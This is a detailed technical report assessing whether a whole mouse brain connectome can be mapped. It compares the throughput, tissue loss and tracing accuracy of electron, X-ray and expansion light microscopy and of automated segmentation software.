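Neither team appears to have announced how much tissue it has imaged or segmented. This is weak evidence of delay, because MICrONS took more than three years after recording from the mouse to release its first public segmentation, in June 2021, and the Allen project began only in September 2023. But imaging speed is a constraint. At the MICrONS rate, five microscopes would need four to five years to image 10 cubic millimetres and more than 200 years to image a whole mouse brain.

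## Tests of electron and X-ray imaging at whole-brain scale

A mouse brain has about 500 times the volume of the largest mapped samples. At the resolution used for the mouse cortex sample, with voxels of 4 by 4 by 40 nm, a whole brain would contain about 8 × 10¹⁷ voxels. To image it in five years with twenty microscopes, each microscope would have to record about 250 million voxels per second without a pause.

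No electron microscope is known to have kept up that speed for months. The fastest design could in theory come within a factor of two of it. The microscopes that imaged the two cubic-millimetre samples were 3 to 12 times too slow. It is also difficult to get the metals to the centre of the brain, and then to slice the brain without losing the paths of its axons.

### Thin slices in a transmission microscope

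A transmission electron microscope sends a broad beam through a slice of tissue, and a camera on the far side records the whole field at once. For the mouse cortex sample, the Allen Institute collected its slices on GridTape, a tape with regularly spaced holes. Each hole has a barcode and is covered by a film that electrons can pass through. The tape runs through the microscope from reel to reel, carrying 5,500 slices per load (Yin, Brittain and colleagues, 2020, *A petascale automated imaging pipeline for mapping neuronal circuits*).

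Each picture covers a square 15 to 21 micrometres wide, so imaging a square millimetre takes 2,600 to 5,100 pictures. Before each picture, a motor moves the slice, which then needs about a tenth of a second to settle, about as long as the exposure. Software checks the focus and overlap of the pictures as they arrive. If too many pictures fail these checks, the microscope images the whole slice again, which happened for about 10 per cent of the slices.

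These interruptions explain why quoted speeds differ so much. With the better of two cameras, each microscope recorded 500 million pixels per second during exposures, but only 100 million once movement and checking were included. Neighbouring pictures also overlap, and the microscopes ran for only about 65 per cent of the time. Allowing for this, Yin and colleagues estimate that one microscope would take 525 days to image a cubic millimetre, a rate of about 34 million useful voxels per second. The average over six months was nearer 20 million, because much of the imaging used the older camera.

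A group at Princeton has reduced the time lost to moving the slice between pictures. Zheng, Own and colleagues (2024), in *Fast imaging of millimeter-scale areas with beam deflection transmission electron microscopy*, use magnetic coils to steer the beam onto nine neighbouring fields in turn and to steer each image back to the camera, so the slice moves only once for every nine pictures. With 40-millisecond exposures, imaging a square millimetre took 8.8 minutes, including 2.2 minutes to advance the tape, find the tissue and focus.

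At a pixel size of 3.6 nm, the Princeton microscope records 213 million useful pixels per second if it never stops. With the Allen Institute's 65 per cent uptime, the rate would be about 138 million. That uptime seems realistic, since one or two of Princeton's four microscopes are usually under repair or in use for testing. At that rate, one microscope would need about 200 years to image a mouse brain. Collins and colleagues give 139.6 years in their comparison of electron and light microscopes, but they assume the microscope runs round the clock.

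The Princeton group has used the method on more than 3,000 slices of hippocampus, each one square millimetre in area, or about 0.14 cubic millimetres in total. It took its first images with exposures of 120 milliseconds, three times as long as the fast setting. To check whether the faster images were good enough for tracing, the group segmented the same area at both settings and judged the results similar by eye. The faster images covered only 20 slices, too few to show how often the software would lose a long axon.

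### Scanning with many beams

A scanning electron microscope sweeps a narrow beam across the surface of the tissue and builds the image pixel by pixel. Electrons don't have to pass through the support, so the slices can lie on ordinary tape or a silicon wafer. A single beam is slow, so manufacturers have built microscopes that sweep many at once. *High-resolution, high-throughput imaging with a multibeam scanning electron microscope* describes one with 61 beams spaced 12 micrometres apart. Each beam images its own small patch, and software merges the patches into a hexagon about 100 micrometres wide.

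The team behind H01, the human cortex sample, imaged it with a 61-beam microscope at a voxel size of 4 by 4 by 33 nm. Zheng and colleagues cite an effective speed of 190 million pixels per second for the microscope, but Collins and colleagues report that the imaging took 326 days, which averages only about 70 million voxels per second.

A newer model with 91 beams can reach 1.8 billion pixels per second during a sweep, because it has more beams and each spends a quarter as long on every pixel. Its advantage over months of work would be smaller, because faster sweeps do not shorten other tasks, such as moving and focusing. The 61-beam microscope recorded about 305 million pixels per second while sweeping, so its effective speed of 190 million implies that nearly 40 per cent of its running time went on those tasks. If they took the same time on the newer model, it would average about 530 million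 pixels per second while running. If it also lost as much time between runs as the H01 microscope, the average would fall to about 200 million. This rough estimate suggests that 20 such microscopes could come close to the five-year target.

*FAST-EM array tomography* describes another multi-beam design, which detects electrons that pass through the slice instead of those coming back from its surface.

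### Removing layers with ions

With voxels 4 nm wide and 40 nm deep, a thin axon running along the plane of the slices may appear in only one or two of them. Ion beams can remove much thinner layers than a knife can. The ion-beam microscopes used for the hemibrain and the male fly remove about 8 nm of the block after each picture. Hayworth compares the process to sandblasting. The beam can be more than a hundred times wider than the layer is thick and still remove it evenly.

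Xu and colleagues made these microscopes reliable enough to image a third of a fly brain, partly by enabling them to recover from malfunctions. But they are extremely slow. The estimate of 46,000 microscope-years for a mouse brain corresponds to less than a million voxels per second per microscope. They also work only on narrow samples, because the ion beam loses energy as it travels along the surface and so removes material unevenly. The beam destroys each layer after it is imaged, so a blurred image cannot be retaken.

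Researchers at Janelia are developing a way to combine ion milling with multi-beam electron microscopy. According to Janelia's *Gas Cluster Ion Beam Scanning Electron Microscopy*, they cut the tissue into sections between 100 nm and 1 micrometre thick and collect them on a silicon wafer. A broad beam of argon clusters, each about 2,000 atoms, then strikes the sections at a shallow angle and removes the top few nanometres over a wide area. A multi-beam microscope images the surface between removals.

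Such images would have nearly cubic voxels. At 8 nm on a side, a mouse brain contains just under 10¹⁸ voxels, only about a quarter more than at 4 by 4 by 40 nm. The thicker sections are also easier to handle and far fewer in number. Ion milling combined with many-beam imaging has produced images of mouse cortex in which software can trace axons, but no one is known to have used the combination on anything close to a whole brain.

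| Method | Voxel size (nm) | Largest brain sample | Voxels per second per microscope, over months | Microscopes needed for a mouse brain in five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission, tape-fed | 4 × 4 × 40 | about 1 mm³, mouse | 20–34 million | 145–250 |
| Transmission, beam deflection | 3.6 × 3.6 × 45 | about 0.14 mm³, hippocampus (at 3 nm pixels) | 138 million (projected) | about 40 |
| Scanning, 61 beams | 4 × 4 × 33 | 1.05 mm³, human | about 70 million | about 85 |
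| Scanning, focused ion beam | 8 × 8 × 8 | 0.054 mm³, male fly | about 0.7 million | about 9,200 |

The last two columns are calculated for a brain of 500 cubic millimetres, using the published times and volumes. The calculation assumes that every microscope always has good slices ready to image.

### How much tissue goes missing

The mouse cortex sample provides the clearest measured rate of loss, about one slice in a thousand. This figure is favourable because it covers only a part of the block that Bae and colleagues chose for its lack of consecutive losses. The team never imaged 1,320 of the slices it cut. Nearly all of these must have come from the 8,000 or so slices outside the chosen part, so roughly one in six slices there went unimaged, though some may have been skipped for reasons other than damage. Even within the chosen part, poor images were common near the top and bottom of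 the cortex, and the tracing there contains many errors.

A whole-brain map could not leave out its worst parts. Cutting a mouse brain into slices of one square millimetre would produce 12.5 million of them. Losing one in a thousand would leave 12,500 gaps, about a dozen of them two slices deep if the losses were independent. The losses would probably cluster, however, because a worn knife or a jammed tape tends to damage several slices in a row. Comparable loss rates for multi-beam and ion-beam imaging are hard to find, so it is not clear which method loses the least tissue.

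Cutting is fast enough to keep up with the microscopes. Collins and colleagues cite a GridTape machine that collected more than 4,000 one-square-millimetre slices in a day. At that speed, one machine would take 8.56 years to cut a mouse brain. Two machines would finish within five years, and a wider knife would reduce the time further. The difficulty is cutting for that long without getting several bad slices in a row.

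### Staining a whole mouse brain

Early methods stained tissue evenly only to a thickness of 0.1 or 0.2 millimetres. Hua, Laserstein and Helmstaedter (2015), in *Large-volume en-bloc staining for electron microscopy-based connectomics*, evenly stained blocks a millimetre across, and many later projects used their recipe. In 2022, *In situ X-ray-assisted electron microscopy staining for large biological samples* still described the lack of a reliable method for thicker samples as an obstacle.

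Song, Feng and Helmstaedter (2023), in *High-contrast en bloc staining of mouse whole-brain and human brain samples*, largely removed this obstacle. They began with samples 2 millimetres across and took X-ray scans after each chemical step to see where the staining became uneven. Soaking the samples longer and changing one chemical solved the problem at that size. They also kept the liquid resin, which later hardens the tissue for cutting, at 4 °C so that it would not start setting before it reached the centre.

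In whole brains and half-brains, osmium needed days to reach the middle, and by then it had damaged the outer parts, where the cortex lies. The damage was visible under the electron microscope but not in X-ray scans. Working at a lower temperature slowed the damaging reaction enough to preserve the cortex. The brains also tended to break apart in a later step, when water entered the tissue and strained it. An extra soak in osmium beforehand made them strong enough to stay in water for up to 100 hours without major breaks.

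The group used the final recipe to stain four half-brains and two whole brains. They then imaged a small volume at the centre of one half-brain and traced 20 randomly chosen axons. The average distance between tracing errors was similar to that in an ordinary small sample, and automatic tracing also gave similar results in both. This is good evidence that the stain reaches the centre well enough to trace axons there. However, 20 axons from one region are too few to rule out a moderate difference, and the group did not test tracing across an entire brain.

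Two kinds of damage remained. The walls of larger blood vessels separated from the surrounding tissue, and tiny breaks still occurred, though rarely, in deep regions rich in myelinated axons (those with a fatty sheath). These regions carry many of the brain's long-distance connections. A break there could cut axons that a whole-brain map needs and a cubic millimetre of cortex cannot provide.

### Dividing the brain and rejoining it

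A brain stained whole may still be too large to cut whole. Collins and colleagues cite reliable cutting of slices 3 millimetres square, but a mouse brain is about a centimetre across. Song and colleagues trimmed one of their stained whole brains to a face of about 4 by 2 millimetres and cut two short series of test slices from its centre, one a millimetre deeper than the other. Neither series had visible damage. This shows that the resin had hardened well enough to cut, but the trimming discarded surrounding tissue, which a mapping project would have to keep.

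The table below shows how often, at most, software can fail to follow an axon across a cut if a project is to lose no more than 5 per cent of the axons that run straight through a centimetre of tissue.

| Thickness of each piece | Cuts crossed in 1 cm | Tolerable failures per cut |
|---|---|---|
| 40 nm (thin slice) | 250,000 | 1 in 5 million |
| 1 micrometre (section for argon milling) | 10,000 | 1 in 195,000 |
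| 20 micrometres (hemibrain slab) | 500 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 millimetre (block) | 10 | 1 in 195 |

Thick blocks therefore tolerate errors much better, even though the tissue is harder to match up across each cut. Neighbouring thin slices look almost alike, whereas the facing surfaces of two blocks may have stretched differently, and the knife may have destroyed some tissue between them. Any method that cuts blocks into thin slices has to meet the requirements for both blocks and slices.

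The slabs of the hemibrain provide one partial test of rejoining, in a much smaller brain. The boundary left by a knife change in the mouse cortex sample provides another. Bae and colleagues combined the partial slices on either side of that boundary into a composite image and aligned the parts closely enough for people to follow axons and dendrites across, but the software still segmented the two parts separately. Neither test gives a failure rate that planners could compare with the table.

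No one is known to have divided a whole mouse brain, imaged the tissue on both sides of the cuts and counted how many axons can be rejoined. Imaging a few thin strips on either side of a cut, taken from regions with thick and thin axons, would be enough to measure how often rejoining fails before a project bought many microscopes.

### X-rays instead of thin slices

X-rays can pass through millimetres of tissue, so X-ray imaging needs far fewer cuts than electron imaging. The sample turns in the beam, and software combines views from many angles into a 3D image, as in a hospital CT scan. Finer detail requires the intense beam of a synchrotron, a large machine in which circulating electrons give off X-rays. It also requires measuring how much the tissue delays the waves, as well as how much it absorbs.

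In holographic tomography, the beam illuminates the whole field, the delayed waves interfere, and software calculates the tissue's structure from the resulting pattern. In ptychography, a beam a few micrometres wide moves across the sample in overlapping steps, a detector records how each spot scatters it, and software searches for the image that fits all the patterns. *Experimental comparison of X-ray ptychographic and holographic nanotomography of metal-stained neuronal tissue* applies both methods to one piece of mouse olfactory bulb, the first brain region to receive signals about smell. The piece was fixed and stained like tissue for electron microscopy, so electron images can be used to check the X-ray images.

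*Nondestructive X-ray tomography of brain tissue ultrastructure* (Bosch, Aidukas and colleagues, 2025) reports that holographic tomography has resolved about 100 nm in a cube 100 micrometres on a side. That is too coarse for thin axons. With ptychography, their group reached 38 nm, apparently the best published result for brain tissue, in a sample of about 10 by 10 by 5 micrometres. A mouse brain would contain a billion pieces of that size.

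The main obstacle was radiation damage. The dose needed rises with the fourth power of the detail, so resolving features half the size takes 16 times the dose. The standard resins began to lose material above an absorbed dose of 6 × 10⁸ grays. Bosch and colleagues switched to a resin developed for nuclear reactors and aircraft, cooled the samples below −178 °C, and wrote software to correct for tissue movement during exposure. In one sample, this correction alone improved the resolution from 70 to about 50 nm.

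The 38 nm image required a dose of about 2.5 × 10⁹ grays, and the new resin withstood more than 1.15 × 10¹⁰. By the fourth-power rule, the higher dose would improve the resolution to about 26 nm, just under the limit of roughly 30 nm suggested for tracing the thinnest axons. Bosch and colleagues cite theoretical work predicting that such a dose would be enough to image a mouse brain at below 20 nm. Better detectors or stains might improve the resolution from 26 nm to below 20 nm at that dose, but the images so far do not demonstrate this.

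After the X-ray scans, the group imaged the same samples with an ion-beam microscope. Membranes and vesicles were intact, so the radiation had not ruined the tissue for electron microscopy. In a sample imaged at a lower dose, people searching small cubes of the X-ray images found 65 per cent of the synapses visible in the electron images, and 80 per cent of the synapses they marked were real. Results at the higher dose tended to be better, but only 29 cubes were available for that test. Software built for electron images also followed many of the larger branches in the X-ray images, but it split or merged some of the thinner ones.

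Speed is much further from the target than resolution. At the slowest settings the group used, a sample of 10 by 10 by 5 micrometres would need roughly seven hours of exposure, a rate of about 1,000 voxels per second. The experiments needed five periods of beam time between 2019 and 2022, at a synchrotron that many other research groups share. Newer synchrotrons are much brighter, but X-ray imaging would have to become about 100,000 times faster to compete with the best electron microscopes.

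The samples were also pillars, carved out with an ion beam that destroyed the tissue around them. To image all of the tissue, Bosch and colleagues propose cutting it into slabs 10 to 50 micrometres thick and up to a centimetre wide. Each slab would rotate about a tilted axis so that the beam never has to pass through it edgewise. Researchers have resolved details below 20 nm this way in materials other than tissue. With 50-micrometre slabs, an axon crossing a centimetre of brain would meet 200 cuts, and software could fail to rejoin it at no more than one in 3,900 of them. X-ray imaging would avoid thin slices but would still depend on rejoining axons between slabs, and no one has measured how well that works in a mouse brain.

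## Tests of light microscopy on expanded tissue

Expansion microscopy enlarges tissue until an ordinary light microscope can resolve thin axons. It doesn't require the ultrathin slices used in electron microscopy or the damaging radiation doses used in X-ray imaging. So far, researchers have used it to trace every neuron only in volumes of about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre or less.

### How a gel enlarges tissue

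The swelling comes from sodium acrylate, which is almost the same as the absorbent gel in nappies. Balwit explains in *Barcoding Brains* that its long chains carry negative charges, and that rinsing the gel removes the sodium ions that balance them, so the chains repel one another. If the tissue's proteins are firmly attached to the chains, the proteins move apart as the gel swells and keep their relative positions.

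The recipe with the best evidence for tracing neurons is LICONN, short for light-microscopy-based connectomics. A group at the Institute of Science and Technology Austria developed it with Google Research and posted a preprint in March 2024. The journal version, *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue*, followed in May 2025. It describes these steps:

1. Researchers pump a fixative through the dead mouse's blood vessels. It contains acrylamide, a building block of the gel, which attaches to proteins. They then cut the brain into slices 50 micrometres thick.
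2. They add epoxides, which give the proteins more attachment points and strengthen the tissue.
3. The ingredients of the first gel soak into the slice and link up into a mesh that holds the proteins.
4. Detergent at 95 °C loosens the tissue over 100 minutes. In water, the gel then swells about fourfold in each direction.
5. A second gel, which does not swell, keeps the first from shrinking.
6. A third gel forms through the other two and swells the sample about fourfold again.
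7. A fluorescent dye that binds to all proteins makes the cells visible.

After each gel sets, the team neutralises any leftover reactive groups so that the next gel does not bond to it.

Together, the two swellings enlarge the tissue about 16 times in each direction. The microscope can separate points about 280 nm apart sideways and 730 nm apart in depth, which correspond to roughly 20 and 50 nm in the original tissue. But the volume to image grows by a factor of about 4,100 (16 cubed), so a mouse brain would swell to about two litres.

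Expansion averaged 15.4-fold, with a standard deviation of about 11 per cent between samples. Software can easily rescale a piece that swelled more than its neighbour. Uneven swelling within a piece is harder to correct and would complicate rejoining axons.

Expanded tissue is mostly water, so light passes through it with little scattering. The LICONN lens can focus 0.6 millimetres into the gel, equivalent to about 39 micrometres of the original tissue, or nearly 1,000 slices for electron microscopy. To go deeper, the team imaged one layer, shaved off most of it and imaged the next. Each cut fell within tissue they had already imaged, so successive images overlapped and left no gaps. Twelve rounds covered a depth of 205 micrometres.

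A whole brain would still require many joins. At the spacing used in that test, an axon running straight through a centimetre of tissue would cross about 585 of them. To lose at most 5 per cent of such axons, software could fail at no more than about one join in 11,000.

The cuts made before expansion have no such overlap. Slices 50 micrometres thick would add 200 cuts per centimetre. The team also adapted the method to slices 300 micrometres thick, which would add only 33, by using stronger anchoring chemicals and four hours of heating. Images of the thicker slices looked equally good, but the team did not repeat its full tracing tests on them.

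### Tracing every neuron in expanded tissue

The largest LICONN sample is a slab of mouse cortex measuring 396 by 109 by 22 micrometres, just under 0.001 cubic millimetres. A spinning-disc confocal microscope imaged it in 6.5 hours, recording 17 million voxels per second including overheads. The microscope scans with about 300 points of light at once and blocks out-of-focus light.

To check whether people could follow axons in such images, the team used mice in which a few neurons produce green fluorescent protein. Two tracers saw only the general protein stain and a starting point on each axon. The green signal then showed whether they had followed the right path. They correctly followed 36 of 37 pieces of axon, with a combined length of 0.88 millimetres. In a similar test on dendrites, they found 259 of 289 spines.

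One error is too few to establish a reliable error rate, and the pieces averaged only 24 micrometres long. At that rate, people would make about 40 errors in tracing a typical mouse neuron, which has 38 millimetres of cable.

The team tested automatic tracing on a block of hippocampus measuring 85 by 69 by 14 micrometres. A flood-filling network made 413 splits and no merges when checked against 99 axons and dendrites traced by hand. A second program, which joins fragments, reduced the splits to 31. It attached some spines to the wrong dendrite but did not merge any axons or dendrites. People then proofread the whole block, which contained 342 millimetres of axon and 119 millimetres of dendrite.

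Januszewski and Jain (2025) conclude in *A new light on neural connections* that LICONN works about as well as electron microscopy, and report that several laboratories have reproduced it. The tests support this conclusion for short distances, but the average piece of axon in the proofread block was only 19 micrometres long, so the block cannot be used to test how well software would follow an axon from one brain region to another.

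### Seeing molecules along with the wiring

Light microscopy can show which proteins each synapse contains. The LICONN team used antibodies that bind to particular proteins and carry coloured dyes. They added them after the first expansion, when the proteins were farther apart and easier to reach. The team labelled bassoon, found on the sending side of synapses, and SHANK2 and PSD95, found on the receiving side of excitatory synapses. Gephyrin marked inhibitory synapses. On 11 spiny dendrites, about 90 per cent of the labelled inputs were excitatory and 10 per cent inhibitory.

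Labels take up colour channels and imaging time, so the team also trained a neural network to predict the locations of bassoon and SHANK2 from the protein stain alone. It scored 0.92 out of 1 for detecting complete excitatory synapses, on a measure that penalises both missed and false detections. The test volume was only 180 cubic micrometres. Inhibitory synapses are less distinct in the protein stain and still needed a label.

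The same approach can show gap junctions, which most existing maps lack. The team labelled connexin-43, a protein in the gap junctions between astrocytes, a type of glia. It did not map the gap junctions between neurons, which a connectome would need to include.

The hippocampal data add to the earlier evidence that missing synapses matter more in mammals than in flies. One dendrite received 303 synapses from 284 axons, and 267 of those axons contacted it only once.

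### Giving neurons a code

A general protein stain gives every neuron the same colour, so software can follow them only by shape. E11 Bio, a California non-profit that develops brain mapping tools, is trying to give each neuron a protein barcode as well. In 2007 a Harvard group made neurons produce random mixtures of fluorescent proteins, a method called Brainbow that gave about 90 distinguishable colours. Adding more colours is difficult because their spectra overlap. Without expansion, blurring also mixes the colours of neighbouring neurons, as *Feasibility of 3D Reconstruction of Neural Morphology Using Expansion Microscopy* points out.

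E11 Bio's method, PRISM, uses short protein tags that antibodies can recognise. Researchers inject a mixture of harmless viruses into a living mouse's brain. Each virus carries the gene for green fluorescent protein joined to one of 18 tags. A neuron takes up a random selection of the viruses and fills its branches with the corresponding tags. After expanding the tissue, the researchers stain and image a few tags, strip off the antibodies with heat, and repeat with others.

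*Combinatorial protein barcodes enable self-correcting neuron tracing with nanoscale molecular context* (Park, Sheridan and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study of about 0.01 cubic millimetres of mouse hippocampus, ten times the volume of the largest LICONN sample. The team expanded the tissue only fivefold, giving voxels of 35 by 35 by 80 nm, and took 12 rounds of images to read the 18 tags and five synaptic proteins. PRISM's voxels have about 40 times the volume of LICONN's, so it needs far fewer of them for the same tissue, but imaging them 12 times removes most of that advantage.

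The team traced only labelled neurons, so the reconstruction is not a dense map. Of the 298 cell bodies in the volume, 146 contained at least one tag.

Park and colleagues report that software could follow these neurons eight times as far before making an error as it could with a single colour. The gain came in two stages. During segmentation, barcodes reduced the corrections needed in a test from 1,466 to 690. Another program then joined nearby fragments with similar codes. In one region, this reduced a measure of splits from 0.144 to 0.057 but raised the measure of merges from 0.010 to 0.029. The segmentation improved overall, though merges are usually more harmful than splits.

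The eightfold gain was measured against images from the same experiment reduced to one colour, so it may not apply to electron microscopy. Even if it did, and corrections fell by the same factor, proofreading a mouse brain would still take about 64,000 person-years, down from the earlier estimate of 510,000.

### How many neurons share a code

If each of 18 tags is either present or absent, there are 2¹⁸, or 262,144, possible codes. If these were spread evenly over the 70 million neurons in a mouse brain, each code would belong to about 270 neurons. The codes alone therefore cannot identify every neuron, but they can distinguish the few that might be confused at a particular spot. The chance that a given neuron shares its code with any of 1,000 neighbours would be only about 0.4 per cent. Among all 1,000, about two pairs would share a code.

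Real codes are much less evenly spread. In the pilot, a tag appeared in 22 per cent of the labelled neurons on average, with a range of about 15 to 36 per cent. Some neurons also take up fewer viruses than others, and neurons with few tags are more likely to match. Of the 146 labelled neurons, 120 had a unique code. The other 26 shared 11 codes, making 20 matching pairs. With evenly spread codes, the expected number of matching pairs would have been 0.04.

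| Assumption | Chance that two neurons match | Average matches for one neuron among 1,000 neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| All 262,144 codes equally common | 1 in 262,144 | 0.004 |
| Each tag independently in 22% of neurons | about 1 in 1,900 | 0.5 |
| As measured in the pilot | about 1 in 530 | 1.9 |

Neurons vary widely around the average in the last row. Seventy per cent of the shared barcodes had only one tag, so a neuron with several tags would be much less likely to share its barcode. Park and colleagues estimate from the measured distribution that half the neurons in a group of about 5,000 would have a unique barcode.

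Errors in reading the tags further increase the risk of false matches. Each 18-tag code differs from 18 others by a single tag, so if the software had to allow for one faint or missing tag, the chance of a false match among 1,000 neighbours would rise from 0.4 per cent to about 7 per cent, even if the codes were evenly spread.

Some evidence suggests that the tags spread well along neurons. Their brightness at the cell body correlated strongly with their brightness at the farthest traced point of the same neuron. But these points all lay within a small block, so the test provides little evidence about thin axons many millimetres from the cell body. The signals were also noisy. Giving the segmentation software all 18 tags separately at first worked no better than averaging them into one image. Park and colleagues suspected that noise and gaps in the signals were the cause, and the results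 improved after they trained a network to even out each tag's brightness along a neuron.

The software can also use the tags' relative brightness to distinguish some neurons that have the same set of tags. An axon's position and direction help narrow down which neuron it belongs to.

How much this helps depends on the width of the gap. The proofread LICONN block contained about four kilometres of axon per cubic millimetre. If axons ran equally in all directions, about two would cross each square micrometre of a cut surface. A patch 22 micrometres wide would contain about 1,000 axons, and one 100 micrometres wide about 20,000. In the larger patch, evenly spread codes would give an average of 0.08 false matches per axon, but the measured distribution of codes would give about 38.

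Barcodes are therefore most useful for small gaps, where there are few candidates. In the pilot, they bridged real gaps of about a micrometre. Park and colleagues also report reconnecting axons and dendrites across hundreds of micrometres, but they simulated those gaps by leaving out data, in tissue where only about half the neurons had tags.

More tags would make neurons less likely to share a code. If every tag appeared in half the neurons, 33 tags would be enough to give any one of 70 million neurons less than a 1 per cent chance of sharing its code. If each appeared in 22 per cent, about 54 would be needed. At the pilot's rate of roughly two proteins per round, reading 54 tags would take about 27 rounds of staining and imaging.

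### Tenfold growth a year

In *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (December 2024), Payne, the founder of E11 Bio, set a goal for the organisation to increase both the imaged volume and the number of possible codes roughly tenfold each year. Payne expected this to lead to a whole mouse brain within five years. A mouse brain is 50,000 times the size of the pilot, so five tenfold increases would be just enough.

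Tenfold annual growth in the number of codes requires three or four new tags a year, each with an antibody that works in expanded tissue and does not bind to the other tags. At the same growth rate, the volume would have had to reach about 0.1 cubic millimetres by the end of 2025 and 1 cubic millimetre by the end of 2026.

| Date | Aim, starting from the pilot | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 0.01 mm³ | Preview of the 18-tag hippocampus pilot |
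| October 2025 | approaching 0.1 mm³ | 0.01 mm³, with 18 tags |
| Mid-2026 | about 0.3 mm³ | No larger dataset known |

The preprint, planned for early 2025, appeared in late September. The images and tracings followed in October, as announced in AWS's *Unlocking the brain's secrets*, and E11 Bio has also released its software and the DNA for its tags. In late May 2026, the newest entries on E11 Bio's list of posts dated from October 2025. In July, its home page, *Scalable brain circuit mapping for transformative neuroscience*, still featured the same volume of 10 million cubic micrometres.

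E11 Bio may have larger unreleased samples, but its published volume has not grown since the pilot. That volume would have to grow about 22-fold a year from mid-2026 to reach a whole brain by the end of 2029.

### How fast light microscopes could image a brain

One microscope running continuously at LICONN's measured speed would need about 390 years to image a mouse brain, nearly twice as long as a beam-deflection electron microscope running 65 per cent of the time. Light-sheet microscopes can be faster. They illuminate a thin plane of tissue from the side, and a camera records the whole plane at once.

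Collins and colleagues combined the published speeds of three light-sheet microscopes with other groups' expansion methods and compared the results with electron microscopy. The table also shows how long imaging would take with $100 million worth of each instrument, counting only the purchase price.

| Method | Voxel size in original tissue (nm) | Years for one microscope | Microscopes for $100 million | Time with all of them |
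|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electron, tape-fed transmission | 4 × 4 × 40 | 1,500 | 400 | 3.75 years |
| Electron, 61-beam scanning | 4 × 4 × 33 | 438 | 25 | 17.5 years |
| Electron, beam deflection | 3.6 × 3.6 × 45 | about 200 (corrected) | 200 | about 1 year (corrected) |
| Lattice light-sheet, 4.5-fold expansion | 12.4 × 12.4 × 30 | 4.7 | 333 | 5 days |
| Axially swept light-sheet, 24-fold expansion | 17.7 × 17.7 × 17.7 | 227 | 833 | about 100 days |
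| Faster axially swept light-sheet, 24-fold expansion | 17.7 × 17.7 × 17.7 | about 124 (corrected) | 962 | about 47 days (corrected) |

Two of the published results contain errors. Collins and colleagues give 139.6 years for beam deflection because of an arithmetic error, not because they assume that the microscope runs round the clock. They use a rate of 0.3 cubic millimetres per microscope per month, but 37 days per cubic millimetre with four microscopes works out to 0.21. For the faster axially swept microscope, they give 155 years based on a sample 3.6 millimetres wide, although the measurement they quote is 4.6 millimetres.

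The figure of five days with lattice light-sheet microscopes is the most striking and the least certain. It is based on an experiment on a mouse olfactory bulb, expanded twofold to 259 cubic millimetres. The microscope imaged the bulb in ten days, using ultraviolet light to dissolve each layer of gel after recording it. The images were good enough to reconstruct axons, but not some dendrites and synapses. Collins and colleagues therefore assume 4.5-fold expansion, which would reduce the lateral voxel size to 12.4 nm.

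But a microscope's optics limit its resolution, however small the voxels are. At best, ordinary light microscopes separate points about 200 nm apart, which is equivalent to 44 nm in the original tissue after 4.5-fold expansion. Tracing the thinnest axons requires a finer resolution of roughly 30 nm. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that they use voxel size as a stand-in for resolution and that their figures are best cases.

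A fairer estimate combines the microscope's recording speed, about 700 million voxels per second, with LICONN's expansion and voxel size. A mouse brain would then contain about 2 × 10¹⁷ voxels, a quarter as many as at typical electron microscopy settings. One microscope would need about nine years of continuous imaging, and two could finish in five. But no one is known to have reached this speed on tissue expanded 16-fold, which contains about a four-thousandth as much protein per cubic millimetre as the original tissue. The weaker signal may require longer exposures, although denser stains and chemical amplification could compensate.

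The Allen Institute built ExA-SPIM (expansion-assisted selective plane illumination microscopy) to image large volumes at lower resolution. Collins and colleagues report a speed of 50 cubic centimetres of expanded tissue per day, with voxels no smaller than 1,000 by 1,000 by 2,500 nm. A mouse brain expanded fivefold would fill 62.5 cubic centimetres and take little more than a day to image. At that expansion, the voxels would be 200 nm wide in the original tissue, which is fine enough to follow individual labelled neurons but far too coarse to map a connectome.

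With 24-fold expansion, the voxels would shrink to about 42 by 42 by 104 nm, and imaging would take 138 days. Collins and colleagues leave ExA-SPIM out of their comparison because such voxels are probably still too coarse. But they are less than twice the volume of PRISM's voxels, so barcodes might make them usable. Twelve rounds of imaging would take one instrument about four and a half years.

### Combining the methods

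The tests so far cover different parts of this process on different samples. LICONN traced neurons densely, but only in tiny blocks. PRISM read barcodes in a larger block, but with less expansion and in only some neurons. ExA-SPIM can image a whole mouse brain, but not finely enough to follow every axon. M'Saad and colleagues combined 24-fold expansion with a stain that shows cell boundaries, but did not image with a light-sheet microscope.

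Payne has shown an example of barcodes with a dense stain in mouse hippocampus, and plans to add LICONN's chemistry to PRISM. No known published connectome combines dense tracing, barcodes and fast light-sheet imaging, even for a cubic millimetre.

Combining them raises problems that did not arise in the separate tests. The antibodies and tags would have to survive many rounds of heating in LICONN's three gels. The images from each round would have to line up to within a fraction of an axon's width, across a sample that is softer and thousands of times larger in volume than the original. In 2024, Collins and colleagues also saw no proven way to cut a whole brain into pieces, before or after expansion, and rejoin them. The overlapping layers in LICONN and the dissolving gel are partial solutions, but if a whole brain is too thick for the chemicals to penetrate evenly, it would still have to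 be cut before expansion.

The viruses would also have to reach nearly every neuron. In the pilot, about half of the neurons close to the injection site had no tag. A dense stain would make such neurons visible, but software would have to trace them by shape alone. The same is true of axons that enter a labelled region from parts of the brain the viruses did not reach.

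## Tests of automatic tracing, proofreading and compression

Whichever microscope takes the images, software has to assign voxels to neurons, and people have to correct its mistakes. In 2025 and 2026, Google Research and others reported much lower error rates in mouse tissue than with earlier software. However, they tested their programs on small samples or isolated decisions, and a mouse brain contains roughly 2,300 kilometres of axons and dendrites.

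### Two ways to segment an image

A flood-filling network traces one neuron at a time. It takes in a small block of the image and a record of which voxels in the block it has already assigned to the neuron. For each voxel, it estimates the probability that the voxel belongs to that neuron. The program then shifts the block in any direction where the neuron seems to continue, and repeats these steps until it finds no further continuation. Because the network's input includes what it has already traced, it can use the neuron's shape to get past a blurred membrane. But it needs a lot of computing, because the blocks overlap and the network processes the same voxels many times.

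A boundary network labels everything in one pass, estimating for each voxel whether the neighbouring voxels belong to the same cell. A second program groups voxels into small fragments wherever the boundaries around them are clear. It then joins fragments, starting with the pairs that have the weakest boundary between them, and stops at a chosen threshold. The software for the mouse visual cortex sample worked this way, with extra rules based on fragment size and type.

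Some newer networks also predict local shape descriptors, which are numbers that describe the size, centre and spread of the part of the cell around each voxel. Learning to predict them makes the network use information from beyond the nearest membrane. Payne, whose team at E11 Bio includes developers of the method, credits it with a hundredfold gain in computing efficiency. E11 Bio uses a version of it to read protein barcodes.

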